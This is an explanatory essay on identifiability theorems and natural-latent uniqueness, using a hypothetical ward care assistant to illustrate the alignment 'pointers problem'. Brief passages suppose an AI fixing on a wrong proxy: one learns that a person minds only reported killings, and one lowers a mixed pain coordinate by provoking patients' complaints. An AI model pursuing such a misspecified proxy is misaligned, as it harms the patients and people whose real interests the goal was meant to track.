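# Recovered latent variables: what identifiability theorems and natural-latent uniqueness leave undetermined, and what that means for pointing at human values

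## Latent variables and the meaning of "unique up to"

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Doctors explain a rash and a fever by an infection, psychologists explain test scores by ability, and physicists explain the pressure of a gas by the motion of its molecules. In each case the hidden quantity explains the visible one, so anyone who wants to know the hidden value has to work backwards from the observations.

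Two bodies of theory describe when this backward inference can succeed. Identifiability theory comes from statistics and machine learning, and the theory of natural latents comes from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Both recover the hidden variable only "up to" some remaining freedom, which can matter a great deal when a system has to act on a variable that somebody cares about.

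### Two models with the same predictions

A generative model is a recipe for producing data. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2023), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, write it in a general form:

$$Z \sim P_z, \qquad X = g(f(Z), \varepsilon)$$

The model draws a latent value $Z$ from a distribution $P_z$. A generator function $f$ maps $Z$ to a point $f(Z)$, and a noise mechanism $g$ combines that point with random noise $\varepsilon$ to produce the observation $X$. Xi and Bloem-Reddy assume that $f$ never maps two different latent values to the same point, because otherwise $f$ would have no inverse, even without noise. We can learn the distribution of $X$ from data, and the question is how much we can then infer about $Z$.

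Suppose that every pupil in a school takes a verbal test and a spatial test, with scores $X_1$ and $X_2$ measured from the school average. One psychologist explains the scores by verbal ability $Z_1$ and spatial ability $Z_2$, two independent quantities that each follow the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1):

$$X_1 = Z_1 + \varepsilon_1, \qquad X_2 = Z_2 + \varepsilon_2$$

A colleague prefers to speak of overall ability $U_1$ and a tilt towards words over shapes, $U_2$, which are also independent and standard normal:

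$$X_1 = \frac{U_1 + U_2}{\sqrt{2}} + \varepsilon_1, \qquad X_2 = \frac{U_1 - U_2}{\sqrt{2}} + \varepsilon_2$$

Substituting $U_1 = (Z_1 + Z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $U_2 = (Z_1 - Z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ turns the colleague's equations into the first psychologist's. The assumptions about the latents still hold, because $U_1$ and $U_2$ each have variance $(1+1)/2 = 1$ and their covariance is $(1-1)/2 = 0$, which makes them independent since they are jointly normal. The two models predict exactly the same distribution of scores, so testing more pupils would not help anyone choose between them. But they describe the pupils differently. A pupil at $(2, 0)$ in the first model, strong with words and average with shapes, is at about $(1.41, 1.41)$ in the second, above average overall and tilted towards words.

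The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made the general point in *Word and Object* (1960), long before machine learning took it up. He compared people who grow up with the same language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants, with the same outline but different twigs inside. In one of his examples, two men both apply the word "red" to the right things. One has normal colour vision, while the other is red-green colour-blind and has painfully learned to rely on combinations of intensity, saturation, shape and setting.

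Some of these differences are only a matter of naming. Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, quotes an example in which Quine swaps the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physical theory. The new text contradicts the old one, yet a layperson would call it the same theory with two labels exchanged. Quine left open whether every theory also has rivals that can't be reconciled with it by redefining terms. Johannesson proves that a consistent theory has such rivals if its axioms can be listed mechanically and it posits infinitely many theoretical entities.

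Even where rivals provably exist, there is evidence that actual minds often do not end up with them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from Quine's problem and then point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be hopeless unless the candidate meanings were already few. They also cite signs that separately trained neural networks largely converge on common internal representations. Convergence may well be the normal case, but Wentworth and Lorell find that it lacks a guarantee, a condition someone could check that would ensure a match.

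### Transformations and equivalence classes

The map that takes $(Z_1, Z_2)$ to $(U_1, U_2)$ is an indeterminacy transformation: it changes the latents and the generator and leaves the predicted observations the same. In the notation of Xi and Bloem-Reddy, a map $A$ is an indeterminacy transformation between models $a$ and $b$ when both models give the same distribution of observations and

$$f_b = f_a \circ A^{-1}$$

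The new generator first undoes $A$ and then does what the old generator did. Doubling $Z_1$ would not qualify in the school example. A generator could preserve the predictions by halving the value again, but the doubled latent would have variance 4, and both psychologists have fixed the variance at 1. So the remaining freedom depends on the assumptions as well as the data.

All the models that the data and assumptions cannot tell apart form an equivalence class. If $\theta$ stands for one complete model, generator and latent distribution together, and $P_\theta$ for the observations that it predicts, its class is

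$$[\theta] = \{\theta' : P_{\theta'} = P_\theta\}$$

Mathematicians describe such a class with the phrase "unique up to". The prime factorization of 12 is unique up to order, because $2 \times 2 \times 3$ and $3 \times 2 \times 2$ differ only in the order of their factors. In general, an object is unique up to a family of changes when any two candidates differ only by a change from that family. The latents in the school example are unique up to rotations and reflections of the plane.

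Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, give the matching definition for a learned representation. Let $e$ be the encoder, the function that a system has learned for turning observations back into latent values. The encoder identifies the true latents up to a family $\mathcal{G}$ if

$$e(f(z)) = h(z) \quad \text{for some } h \in \mathcal{G}$$

If we generate an observation from the true latent $z$ and encode it, we get $h(z)$ for some distortion $h$. The theorem specifies the family that $h$ belongs to, but not which member of that family it is.

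The same idea has a long history in measurement theory. As *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) recounts, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the changes that turn one legitimate set of numbers into another. Inches and centimetres measure length equally well, so length is unique up to the choice of unit. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in their zero point as well as their unit. Stevens's practical rule was to use only statistics that do not depend on which legitimate scale is chosen.

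### Four kinds of transformation

Four families of transformation come up often. Joshi and colleagues illustrate them with an electrical circuit. Two of the circuit's quantities are enough here, the ambient temperature $T$ and the current $I$. The true latent is the pair $(T, I)$, and a system has learned some other pair.

| Transformation | What it does to the coordinates | Example of what the system learns |
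|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reorders them | $(I,\ T)$ |
| Elementwise reparametrization | Replaces each one by an invertible function of itself alone | $(\tanh T,\ \sqrt[3]{I})$ |
| Affine map | Mixes them linearly and invertibly, then adds constants | $(2T + I + 5,\ T - I)$ |
| Arbitrary bijection | Matches old points to new points one to one, in any way whatever | The point $(T, I)$ turned about the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin |

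A permutation preserves every value and loses only the information about which coordinate is which. After an elementwise reparametrization, each learned number still tracks one physical quantity, but the scale may be stretched unevenly or reversed, since $-T$ is an invertible function of $T$. An affine map keeps equally spaced points on a line equally spaced, but it can mix the coordinates. In the pair $(2T + I + 5,\ T - I)$, for example, neither number measures temperature alone. An arbitrary bijection guarantees only that different states of the circuit have different codes.

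These families overlap, but they can't all be ranked from mild to severe. Every permutation is an affine map, and a change of unit is both affine and elementwise. But $\tanh T$ is elementwise and not affine, while $T - I$ is affine and not elementwise. A guarantee up to affine maps therefore allows some changes that a guarantee up to elementwise reparametrization rules out, and vice versa, so neither is stronger.

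Theorems often grant two of these freedoms together. A common form, which *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) sets out, is

$$Z_j = \psi_j\big(Z^*_{\pi(j)}\big)$$

Here $Z^*$ is the true latent, $\pi$ is a permutation and each $\psi_j$ is an invertible function of one number. Every learned coordinate then corresponds to exactly one true coordinate, but we don't know which one or what function relates them. Weaker results recover only blocks of coordinates and allow any invertible mixing within each block.

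*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) treats the order and signs of the coordinates as generally impossible to determine. For example, nothing in a scene settles whether its horizontal axis should run from left to right or from right to left. This ambiguity is harmless when the coordinates only describe the scene, but it matters when an instruction refers to them. If somebody has told a machine to increase coordinate 1, then swapping coordinates 1 and 2, or reversing coordinate 1, changes what the machine will do, even though every prediction stays the same.

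Nelson and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of "recovering the latents". A model is statistically identifiable if training it again yields the same representation up to a simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if the representation also matches some hidden part of the process that produced the data. Repeated training runs could therefore yield equivalent representations that all fail to capture the variable somebody wanted.

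*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) rejects the common premise that the world has one privileged set of "true" latents for a learner to find. On that view, identifiability results recover only an equivalence class. This may be right about the world in general, but human values are a special case because the target is a variable in somebody's head, with whatever structure that person's model gives it.

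### Why human values depend on latent variables

People usually care about things they infer from what they see and hear, such as whether a friend is loyal or a child is in pain, rather than about the sense data itself. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on AI alignment, generalizes this to claim that the inputs to human values are latent variables in people's own models of the world. A person can want a stranger to be happy without ever learning whether the stranger is. They also want the happiness to be real, so a grimace mistaken for a smile would not satisfy what they want.

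In the essay's leading example, an AI shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low when the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice killings that no reporter found. From these rankings, the AI could conclude that the person objects only to mass killings that are reported in the news. It would then have fitted the person's estimates, which depend on the pictures, and missed the variable that the person was estimating.

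The system also can't just adopt the person's model of the world, because that model may predict badly, and plans that rely on it will then fail. But if the system keeps its own better model, the variable the person cares about may not appear there in recognizable form, or at all. The essay's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. Pain and friendship are more likely to have a match in the system's model, but the system still has to find the matching variable and attach its own goal to it. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* distinguishes having such a goal from only recording what people mean by their words, which a system could do while pursuing something else.

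A pointer specifies which variable a system's goal refers to, and which ordering or scale on that variable. "Coordinate 1, lower is better" is a crude pointer. It is correct only if coordinate 1 is the intended variable and its values run in the intended direction. Permuting the coordinates can break the first condition, and reversing the scale can break the second.

Researchers have so far worked out few examples of this kind in detail. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay from June 2026, criticizes writing on natural latents for repeatedly using gases, dogs and trees as examples and very rarely discussing friendship or loyalty, although much of the surrounding debate concerns such values. An example involving a value is therefore useful, even if it has to be simple.

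### A care assistant with two coordinates

Imagine a software assistant that helps to look after patients on a hospital ward. It receives sound and video from the room, pulse readings and the nurses' notes. From these it has learned a model in which two latent coordinates describe a patient's day:

$$z = (p, c)$$

Here $p$ is the patient's pain, from 0 for none to 10 for the worst, and $c$ is the number of complaints the patient makes. The assistant doesn't receive either number directly, so it has to infer the pain from signs such as a wince or a racing pulse and pick the complaints out of the recorded sound.

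The two coordinates usually rise and fall together, but not always. A stoical patient may be at $(8, 0)$, in severe pain and silent, while an anxious one is at $(2, 6)$. Quine used almost the same example when he asked how a child learns to say "Ouch". Adults cannot feel the child's pain, so they reward the word when they see a wince or a blow and discourage it when the child looks unhurt. The training works because outward signs and inward pain have tended to go together, but the adults respond only to the outward signs.

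The hospital wants the assistant to reduce pain, so its pointer must pick out $p$ rather than $c$ or a mixture of the two, and must specify which end of the scale is worse. If the assistant must divide its attention between patients, the spacing of the scale also matters, because someone has to decide whether reducing pain from 8 to 6 is worth as much as reducing it from 4 to 2. The assistant's designers can see only the coordinates the system has learned, not $p$ and $c$ themselves, so they must rely on some guarantee about how those coordinates relate to the patient's pain.

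An identifiability theorem guarantees that, if its assumptions hold, any two models that fit the data equally well have latents that differ only by a transformation from a stated family. Natural-latent theory guarantees that two variables determine each other completely if each accounts for everything that a chosen set of observations have in common and can be worked out from any one of those observations alone.

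## Working out which transformations an identifiability theorem leaves open

A model's assumptions determine which transformations its identifiability theorem leaves open, and in simple cases we can find these transformations with a few lines of algebra. We first write down the map that relates two given fits, then work out which maps of that kind the assumptions permit.

### The map between two fits

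Suppose two research groups fit models to the same unlimited supply of data. Group $a$ arrives at a generator $f_a$ and a latent distribution $P_a$, group $b$ arrives at $f_b$ and $P_b$, and both models predict the observations perfectly. To translate between them, we take a latent value $z$ from the first model, generate the corresponding observation, and look up the latent value that the second model gives to that observation:

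$$A(z) = f_b^{-1}(f_a(z))$$

Xi and Bloem-Reddy call this map the generator transform. For example, suppose one group explains the height of a column of mercury by a temperature $z$ in Celsius, with a height of $2 + z/10$ centimetres, and the other by a temperature $w$ in Fahrenheit, with a height of $2 + (w - 32)/18$ centimetres. The first model gives a height of 4 centimetres when $z = 20$, and the second gives the same height when $w = 68$. The generator transform is $A(z) = 1.8z + 32$, the usual conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

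The lookup works only if each generator is injective (no two of its latent values give the same observation) and both generators reach the same set of points. It also requires that whenever two models give the same distribution of noisy observations, their noiseless points $f_a(Z_a)$ and $f_b(Z_b)$ have the same distribution. Independent Gaussian noise of a fixed size, added to each observation, meets this last condition.

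Now we can apply $f_b^{-1}$ to both sides. Writing $\overset{d}{=}$ for "has the same distribution as",

$$f_a(Z_a) \overset{d}{=} f_b(Z_b) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad A(Z_a) \overset{d}{=} Z_b$$

So $A$ maps the latent distribution $P_a$ onto $P_b$. The converse also holds, because applying $f_b$ to both sides of the second statement gives the first. Two fits therefore predict the same data if and only if their generator transform maps one latent distribution onto the other. Rearranging the definition of $A$ gives $f_b = f_a \circ A^{-1}$, so $A$ is an indeterminacy transformation. It is the only one between these two fits, apart from differences on a set of latent values with probability zero, because solving that equation for $A$ gives $f_b^{-1} \circ f_a$.

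### Which maps survive

A modeller rarely has two particular fits in hand, but does know which generators and which latent distributions the model permits. Call these classes $\mathcal{F}$ and $\mathcal{P}_z$. Each one gives a set of maps:

- $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{F})$ contains every map $f_b^{-1} \circ f_a$ that we can form from two permitted generators.
- $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{P}_z)$ contains every bijection that carries some permitted latent distribution onto a permitted one.

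Xi and Bloem-Reddy's main theorem states that the indeterminacy transformations of the model $\mathcal{M}$ are exactly the maps that belong to both sets:

$$\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{M}) = \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{F}) \cap \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{P}_z)$$

Every map in $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{F})$ is a bijection, because the generators are injective and reach the same points. A theorem that establishes recovery only "up to a bijection" under these assumptions therefore restates what the modeller assumed. Each further assumption removes members from one of the two sets, so it can shrink their intersection but never enlarge it.

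Extra datasets work the same way. If several environments share a generator but differ in their latent distributions, a map survives only if it carries the permitted distributions onto each other in every environment. Adding an environment can therefore shrink the set of surviving maps but never enlarge it.

A better inference method does not reduce the ambiguity, because neither set depends on how the learner fits the model. Zhang, Li and Zheleva (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from Network Data*, added an encoder that reads known protein-interaction networks to a model of gene activity. The encoder improved the model's predictions of the effects of perturbing genes. But the class of generative models was the same as in earlier work, so the earlier guarantee and its ambiguity still apply.

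The theorem's derivation can fail when observations are discrete. Suppose the care assistant's only data is whether each patient winced, and 30% did. The chance of wincing may have been close to 0.3 for every patient, or close to 1 for some and close to 0 for the rest. These two fits predict the same observations but differ in their noiseless quantities, so the derivation fails at its first step. Xi and Bloem-Reddy expect this failure in most models that combine continuous latents with discrete observations.

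The theorem also describes what can be recovered from unlimited data. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei, 2026) notes that researchers have studied identifiability much more than estimation from finite samples. The paper's estimation method needs stronger assumptions than many identifiability theorems do, including a linear generator and a known causal graph.

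### The ladder of assumptions

The table below lists the main classes of surviving transformations and the assumptions behind them. Some of the results use interventions, which are experiments or other changes that alter how a latent variable is produced. A perfect intervention cuts a latent off from its causes, while an imperfect one only modifies their influence. The last column uses the care assistant's two latents, pain $p$ and complaints $c$, to give an example of what a fitted model may learn in place of $c$.

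| What remains open | Assumptions | Learned in place of $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Any bijection that carries one permitted latent distribution onto another | Independent latents, any injective generator | A curved mixture of $p$ and $c$ |
| Rotations and reflections | Standard Gaussian latents, linear generator | $0.8p + 0.6c$ |
| Affine maps | Polynomial generator | $2p + c + 5$ |
| Permutation, and mixing with certain parents | Varied imperfect interventions, smooth invertible generator | $c + p^2$ |
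| Permutation and elementwise reparametrization | Perfect interventions on every latent, smooth invertible generator | $c^3$ |
| Permutation and scaling | Linear generator, with either independent non-Gaussian latents or perfect interventions | $-3c$ |
| Nothing | Latent distributions frozen in advance, plus several environments or a triangular generator | $c$, on the frozen scale |

The rows run only roughly from weak guarantees to strong ones, since affine maps and elementwise reparametrizations cannot be ranked.

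### Independent latents

Independent component analysis (ICA) models observations as a function of statistically independent latents. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that if this function is unrestricted, independence leaves the latents largely undetermined.

Suppose two latents are independent and standard normal. At any given distance from the origin, every direction is equally likely, so we can rotate each circle around the origin by its own angle without changing the joint distribution. If the angle is 90 degrees times the radius, the point $(1, 0)$ moves to $(0, 1)$ and the point $(2, 0)$ moves to $(-2, 0)$. The new coordinates are also independent and standard normal, and an unrestricted generator can undo the rotation before it produces the observation. But as the old first coordinate increases from 0, with the second held at 0, the new first coordinate rises, falls and changes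 sign.

The same problem arises with non-Gaussian latents. We can stretch each continuous coordinate until it is Gaussian, apply the swirl, and then reverse the stretching. The resulting coordinates are independent and have the original distribution, but they mix the original coordinates as badly as in the Gaussian case.

A linear generator rules out the swirl, because the generator transform between two linear generators is itself linear. The two psychologists' models of test scores are factor analysis models, which combine a linear generator with standard Gaussian latents. A matrix $R$ maps the standard Gaussian distribution to itself exactly when $RR^\top$, the covariance of $RZ$, is the identity matrix. These matrices are the rotations and reflections.

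Suppose, for simplicity, that pain and complaints vary independently on some ward, and that both follow the standard normal distribution when we measure them in standard deviations from the average. Apart from noise, one model explains a patient's pulse and the sound level in the room by the matrix $F_a$, so that the pulse is $2p + c$ and the sound level is $p + 3c$. We rotate the latents by $R$ and compensate in the generator:

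$$F_a = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad F_b = F_a R^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 2.2 \\ -1.8 & 2.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both generators give the observations the same covariance matrix:

$$F_a F_a^\top = F_b F_b^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 5 \\ 5 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

Gaussian variables with the same mean and covariance have the same distribution, so no amount of data can distinguish the two models. A patient at $(1, 0)$ in the first model is at $(0.6, 0.8)$ in the second, and both models predict a pulse of 2 and a sound level of 1. But the first coordinate of the second model is $0.6p - 0.8c$, so an assistant that tried to lower it could do so by provoking complaints.

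Linear ICA keeps the linear generator and requires the latents to be independent and non-Gaussian. Suppose that $p$ and $c$ are uniform between $-1$ and $1$, so they fill a square. The same rotation tilts this square. The first rotated coordinate reaches its maximum of 1.4 only at one corner, where the second is 0.2, so the two are no longer independent. Comon proved in 1994 that linear ICA leaves only permutations and scalings open. Scaling remains open because ICA learns the latents' distributions along with the generator instead of fixing their variances.

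### Polynomial generators

Assuming a linear generator is very restrictive, since few sensors respond in exact proportion to their causes. Polynomial generators are more flexible and still leave only affine maps open, at least when the observations have enough components.

Suppose that every permitted generator is a polynomial of degree at most 2, and that we can recover each latent and its square as linear combinations of the observation's components. Let $A_j(z)$ be the second model's $j$-th latent, written as a function of the first model's latents $z$. Both $A_j(z)$ and $A_j(z)^2$ are then linear combinations of the components, which are polynomials in $z$ of degree at most 2 under the first model. Since $A_j(z)$ is a polynomial whose square has degree at most 2, it has degree at most 1. The map from the first model's latents to the second's is therefore affine, and the same reasoning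 works for any finite degree.

This argument restricts the generator but not the latent distribution, so the coordinates can still mix. Researchers usually combine it with information about the latents. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) reports a result by Ahuja and co-authors in which some block of latents has the same distribution in every environment. With a polynomial generator, the learner recovers that block up to an affine map within it.

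The assumption is hard to check. On a bounded range, high-degree polynomials can closely approximate any smooth generator, including two generators that differ by a swirl. With finite data, a fit that is far from affine may therefore go undetected.

### Imperfect interventions

The latent variables in a hospital ward are not independent, because pain causes complaints. Causal representation learning allows for such dependence by treating the latents as the nodes of a causal graph, with arrows from causes (parents) to effects (children). The learner then has to recover both the variables and the arrows from data collected in several environments, between which some of the causal mechanisms differ.

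Let $p$ be a cause of $c$, and write

$$c = m(p) + \varepsilon$$

where $m(p)$ is the number of complaints to expect at a given level of pain and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise. A nurse who asks patients to complain less performs an imperfect intervention, since pain still influences what they do. Now replace $c$ by $c' = c + g(p)$ for some function $g$. The new variable obeys an equation of the same form, $c' = (m + g)(p) + \varepsilon$. Whatever an imperfect intervention does to $m$ or to the noise in the first description, a matching intervention does it in the second.

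In the extreme case, $g = -m$ and $c'$ is just $\varepsilon$, the part of the complaints that the pain doesn't predict. If the interventions only change the noise, this description fits the data just as well, even though its latents are independent and have no arrow between them. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, use this rival solution to explain why imperfect interventions are generally insufficient for full recovery.

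More varied interventions can still recover the arrows. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) allows perfect or imperfect interventions that change one or several latents at once and have unknown targets. Earlier results for such environments either required a linear generator or recovered only part of the graph. Ng and colleagues recover the whole graph with a smooth invertible generator, provided the latents follow equations like the one above with Gaussian noise, or a version in which the size of the noise may vary.

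The graph limits this mixing. Suppose pain causes complaints and complaints bring attention from nurses, so the arrows run $p \to c \to n$. If we replace $c$ with $c' = c + p$, attention depends on $c' - p$, so the new description needs an arrow from $p$ to $n$, which the recovered graph rules out. If pain also attracts attention directly, that arrow is already there and the replacement is allowed. In general, a parent can be mixed into a variable's coordinate only if it is also a parent of each of that variable's children. Ng and colleagues call such parents the surrounding parents.

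This result still helps the hospital. Pain has no parents in the example, so no other latent can mix into its coordinate, and the learner recovers it up to its position in the list and a function of itself. Only the complaints coordinate mixes the two latents. But this depends on pain really having no parents among the latents, and the theorem needs a lot of data. For two latents and one arrow, its conditions for varied mechanisms require eight sufficiently different environments.

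Yao and colleagues reach the stronger conclusion that one imperfect intervention on each latent is enough for elementwise recovery. They assume that the learner knows which environment intervenes on which latent, in causal order. They also assume that some property of the latents stays the same between environments but would change if any other latent entered the mixture. This second assumption rules out rivals such as $c + g(p)$, so the stronger conclusion holds only where such mixtures really would change the property.

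Yao and colleagues show that the changes useful for identification need not be causal interventions. In one simulation, three latents form a chain $z_1 \to z_2 \to z_3$. They gave $z_2$ a new distribution but kept $z_3$ responding to the old value of $z_2$, which no physical experiment could do. They then trained a model to find two coordinates whose distribution stayed the same. A regression on those coordinates explained about 86% of the variance in $z_1$, 87% in $z_3$ and only 6.5% in $z_2$. The unchanged distribution was enough to separate the block $(z_1, z_3)$ from $z_2$, although the coordinates may still mix $z_1$ and $z_3$.

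### Perfect interventions

A perfect intervention removes the leak from parents altogether. Suppose that, in two separate experiments, the staff give each patient a script with a number of complaints drawn by lot. The draws follow the density $q(c)$ in the first experiment and $q'(c)$ in the second. Pain has the same density $\rho(p)$ in both, so the ratio of the two joint densities is

$$\frac{\rho(p)\,q(c)}{\rho(p)\,q'(c)} = \frac{q(c)}{q'(c)}$$

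A rival model with latents $(z_1, z_2)$ must give the same ratio at the corresponding point, because the change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. It must also represent the two experiments as perfect interventions on one of its latents, say $z_j$, so its ratio depends on $z_j$ alone. If $q(c)/q'(c)$ is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing in $c$, we can solve for $c$, so $c$ is a function of $z_j$ alone. Repeating the argument for every latent leaves only a permutation and elementwise reparametrization.

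This is the core of the proof by von Kügelgen and colleagues, which covers any number of latents and requires two different perfect interventions on each. For two latents, they need only one perfect intervention on each and one dataset without interventions, but they must also assume that the original and altered mechanisms do not match each other by a special coincidence.

In the general result, the learner must know which two datasets share a target, but not which latent that target is. Ng and colleagues point out that when each intervention changes a single latent, this amounts to knowing all the targets up to the names of the variables. Biologists, among others, often don't have this information.

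### What further experiments cannot settle

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that more experiments cannot remove the remaining freedom. If a representation differs from the true one only by an elementwise reparametrization and a relabelling of the graph, then for every intervention on the true latents, there is an intervention on equally many of the alternative latents that produces exactly the same observations.

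The proof constructs the matching intervention. Let $v$ be one of the true latents and $z$ its counterpart, with $v = \psi(z)$. If a perfect intervention gives $v$ the density $\tilde{p}(v)$, then the matching one gives $z$ the density

$$\tilde{q}(z) = \tilde{p}(\psi(z))\,|\psi'(z)|$$

which is the usual formula for a change of variable. For an imperfect intervention the construction translates the values of the parents in the same way.

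On the ward, the latent might be a pain score $p$ in one model and relief, defined as $10 - p$, in another. A trial that lowers patients' pain to between 0 and 2 in the first model raises their relief to between 8 and 10 in the second. In both models, the trial intervenes on a single latent, and the predicted winces, pulse readings and notes are the same. No drug trial can therefore establish from such data whether a higher number means more pain or less. The hospital would need other information, such as a patient's own rating or an assumption about how pain shows in the observations.

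The freedom to relabel is milder, because the arrows move with the labels. If the learned graph has an arrow from coordinate 2 to coordinate 1, and we know that pain causes complaints, then coordinate 2 is the pain. But if pain and fear both cause complaints and neither causes the other, they occupy the same position in the graph, and we can't tell from the arrows alone which is which.

Some causal facts are the same in every equivalent representation. One is the strength of an arrow, which von Kügelgen and colleagues measure by comparing the joint distribution of the latents with the distribution that would result from cutting that arrow. Researchers can therefore ask how strongly pain drives complaints without first agreeing on a scale for either.

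### Restricting the scale

The theorem about intersections shows how to combine such results. Perfect interventions leave open permutations and elementwise functions, and a linear generator leaves open linear maps. The maps in both sets permute the coordinates and multiply each by a constant. Squires and co-authors obtained this class in 2023 for linear causal models with linear generators and perfect interventions. With polynomial generators, the intersection also includes a shift in each coordinate. Von Kügelgen and colleagues list that result under Ahuja and co-authors in their comparison of earlier work.

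On such a scale, a reduction in pain from 8 to 6 is again the same size as one from 4 to 2. But the constant may be negative, so the direction of the scale is still undetermined.

Another way to restrict the scale is to use latents that have only a few values. Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, study latents that are either 0 or 1, such as whether a pupil has mastered a skill. Three such latents have $2^3 = 8$ joint states, and a bijection can do no more than permute those states, in one of 40,320 ways. Zhang, Wang and Gu reduce this number in two steps:

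- They first assume that each latent affects some observed variable that any given other latent does not. Only 48 permutations survive, which swap latents or exchange a latent's 0 and 1.
- They then assume that a response is always higher when a pupil has all the skills behind it than when any is missing. This rules out the exchanges of 0 and 1 and leaves the 6 ways of ordering the three latents.

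The result needs no interventions, but it needs enough measurements (at least seven for three latents) and excludes a negligible set of exceptional parameter values. It also covers yes-or-no observations. A separate argument about how several measurements vary together first shows that any rival fit must be a permutation of the states. A single record of winces could not establish this. The drawback of the added certainty for a quantity like pain is that a latent with the values "in pain" and "not in pain" can't represent severity.

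*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) also replaces interventions with an assumption about structure. It covers large systems, such as networks of neurons, whose parts influence each other through a few hidden factors. For each factor, some parts must influence only that factor and some must respond only to it, though the researcher does not need to know which. The factors are then unique up to simple reparametrizations, which is about as much as perfect interventions achieve in general.

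### Freezing the latent distribution

Factor analysis has no scaling ambiguity because it fixes the latent distribution before fitting. Fixing one latent distribution is generally not enough to remove ambiguity from nonlinear models. The swirl maps the standard Gaussian distribution onto itself, so fixing that distribution doesn't rule it out if the generator is unrestricted. Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove full uniqueness under either of two additional conditions.

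One condition restricts the generator to a triangular form. With two latents and two observed variables, this means

$$x_1 = f_1(z_1), \qquad x_2 = f_2(z_1, z_2)$$

where each function increases in its last argument. The generator transform between two such generators has the same form, and the only map of this form that carries a distribution onto itself is the identity. The restriction requires as many observed variables as latents, which excludes most images and recordings. Freezing is also essential. If the model learns the distributions of its independent latents instead, elementwise reparametrization returns.

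The other condition leaves the generator unrestricted but uses several environments, each with its own frozen distribution. Suppose that the latents are Gaussian with unit variances and no correlation, and that their mean is $(0,0)$ in the first environment, $(1,0)$ in the second and $(0,1)$ in the third. The logarithm of the ratio between the second density and the first is

$$\log \frac{p_2(z)}{p_1(z)} = z_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

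A map that preserves both distributions must preserve this ratio, so it cannot change $z_1$. Comparing the third environment with the first shows that it cannot change $z_2$ either. The identity is therefore the only transformation left open, however complicated the generator is.

The resulting uniqueness is partly a matter of convention. Suppose most patients have little pain and a few have a great deal, but a model with one latent and an increasing generator freezes the distribution of pain as a bell curve. To fit the data, the model has to stretch the crowded lower end of the scale and compress the upper end. All groups that fit the model will agree on each patient's number, but they will all understate a reduction in pain from 8 to 6 relative to one from 2 to 0. In the terms of Nelson and colleagues, the model is statistically identifiable, but its scale does not match the hidden quantity.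 Xi and Bloem-Reddy leave open how to choose the frozen distributions, and recommend publishing the frozen parameters with any results so other groups can reproduce the results.

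## Working out what natural-latent uniqueness leaves open

In natural-latent theory, we choose some observables and check whether a variable meets two conditions over them. Unlike identifiability theorems, the theory doesn't restrict the generator or the latent distribution.

### Mediators and redunds

Suppose the care assistant observes each patient's facial expression $X_1$ on video and pulse reading $X_2$. For simplicity, suppose also that every patient is in no pain, moderate pain or severe pain, and that neither the expression nor the pulse ever indicates the wrong level. The table shows how many patients in every 100 have each combination.

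| | Pulse 60 | Pulse 70 | Pulse 80 | Pulse 90 | Pulse 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral face | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frown | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Wince | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Tears | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The patients in no pain are in the top two rows, those in moderate pain are the ones who frown, and those in severe pain are in the bottom two rows.

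A latent $\Lambda$ is a mediator if the observables are independent given its value:

$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_j P(X_j \mid \Lambda)$$

Pain is a mediator in this table because face and pulse are independent at each level of pain. Of the patients in no pain, 40% smile whether their pulse is 60 or 70. Patients in moderate pain always frown, and patients in severe pain always have a pulse of 110. In both of those groups one of the two variables is constant, so it is independent of the other.

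A latent $\Lambda'$ is a redund if we can compute it from each observable alone:

$$\Lambda' = f_j(X_j) \quad \text{for every } j$$

Pain is also a redund, since we can work out which of the three levels a patient is at from either the face or the pulse alone. It meets both conditions, so it is a natural latent over the face and the pulse.

Many variables meet only one of the two conditions. The face is a mediator, because it is constant once we know it, but it isn't a redund, because we can't tell from a pulse of 60 whether the patient is smiling. Whether the patient is in any pain is a redund but not a mediator. Among the patients in pain, those who frown have a pulse of 80 or 90 and those who wince have a pulse of 110, so the face still carries information about the pulse.

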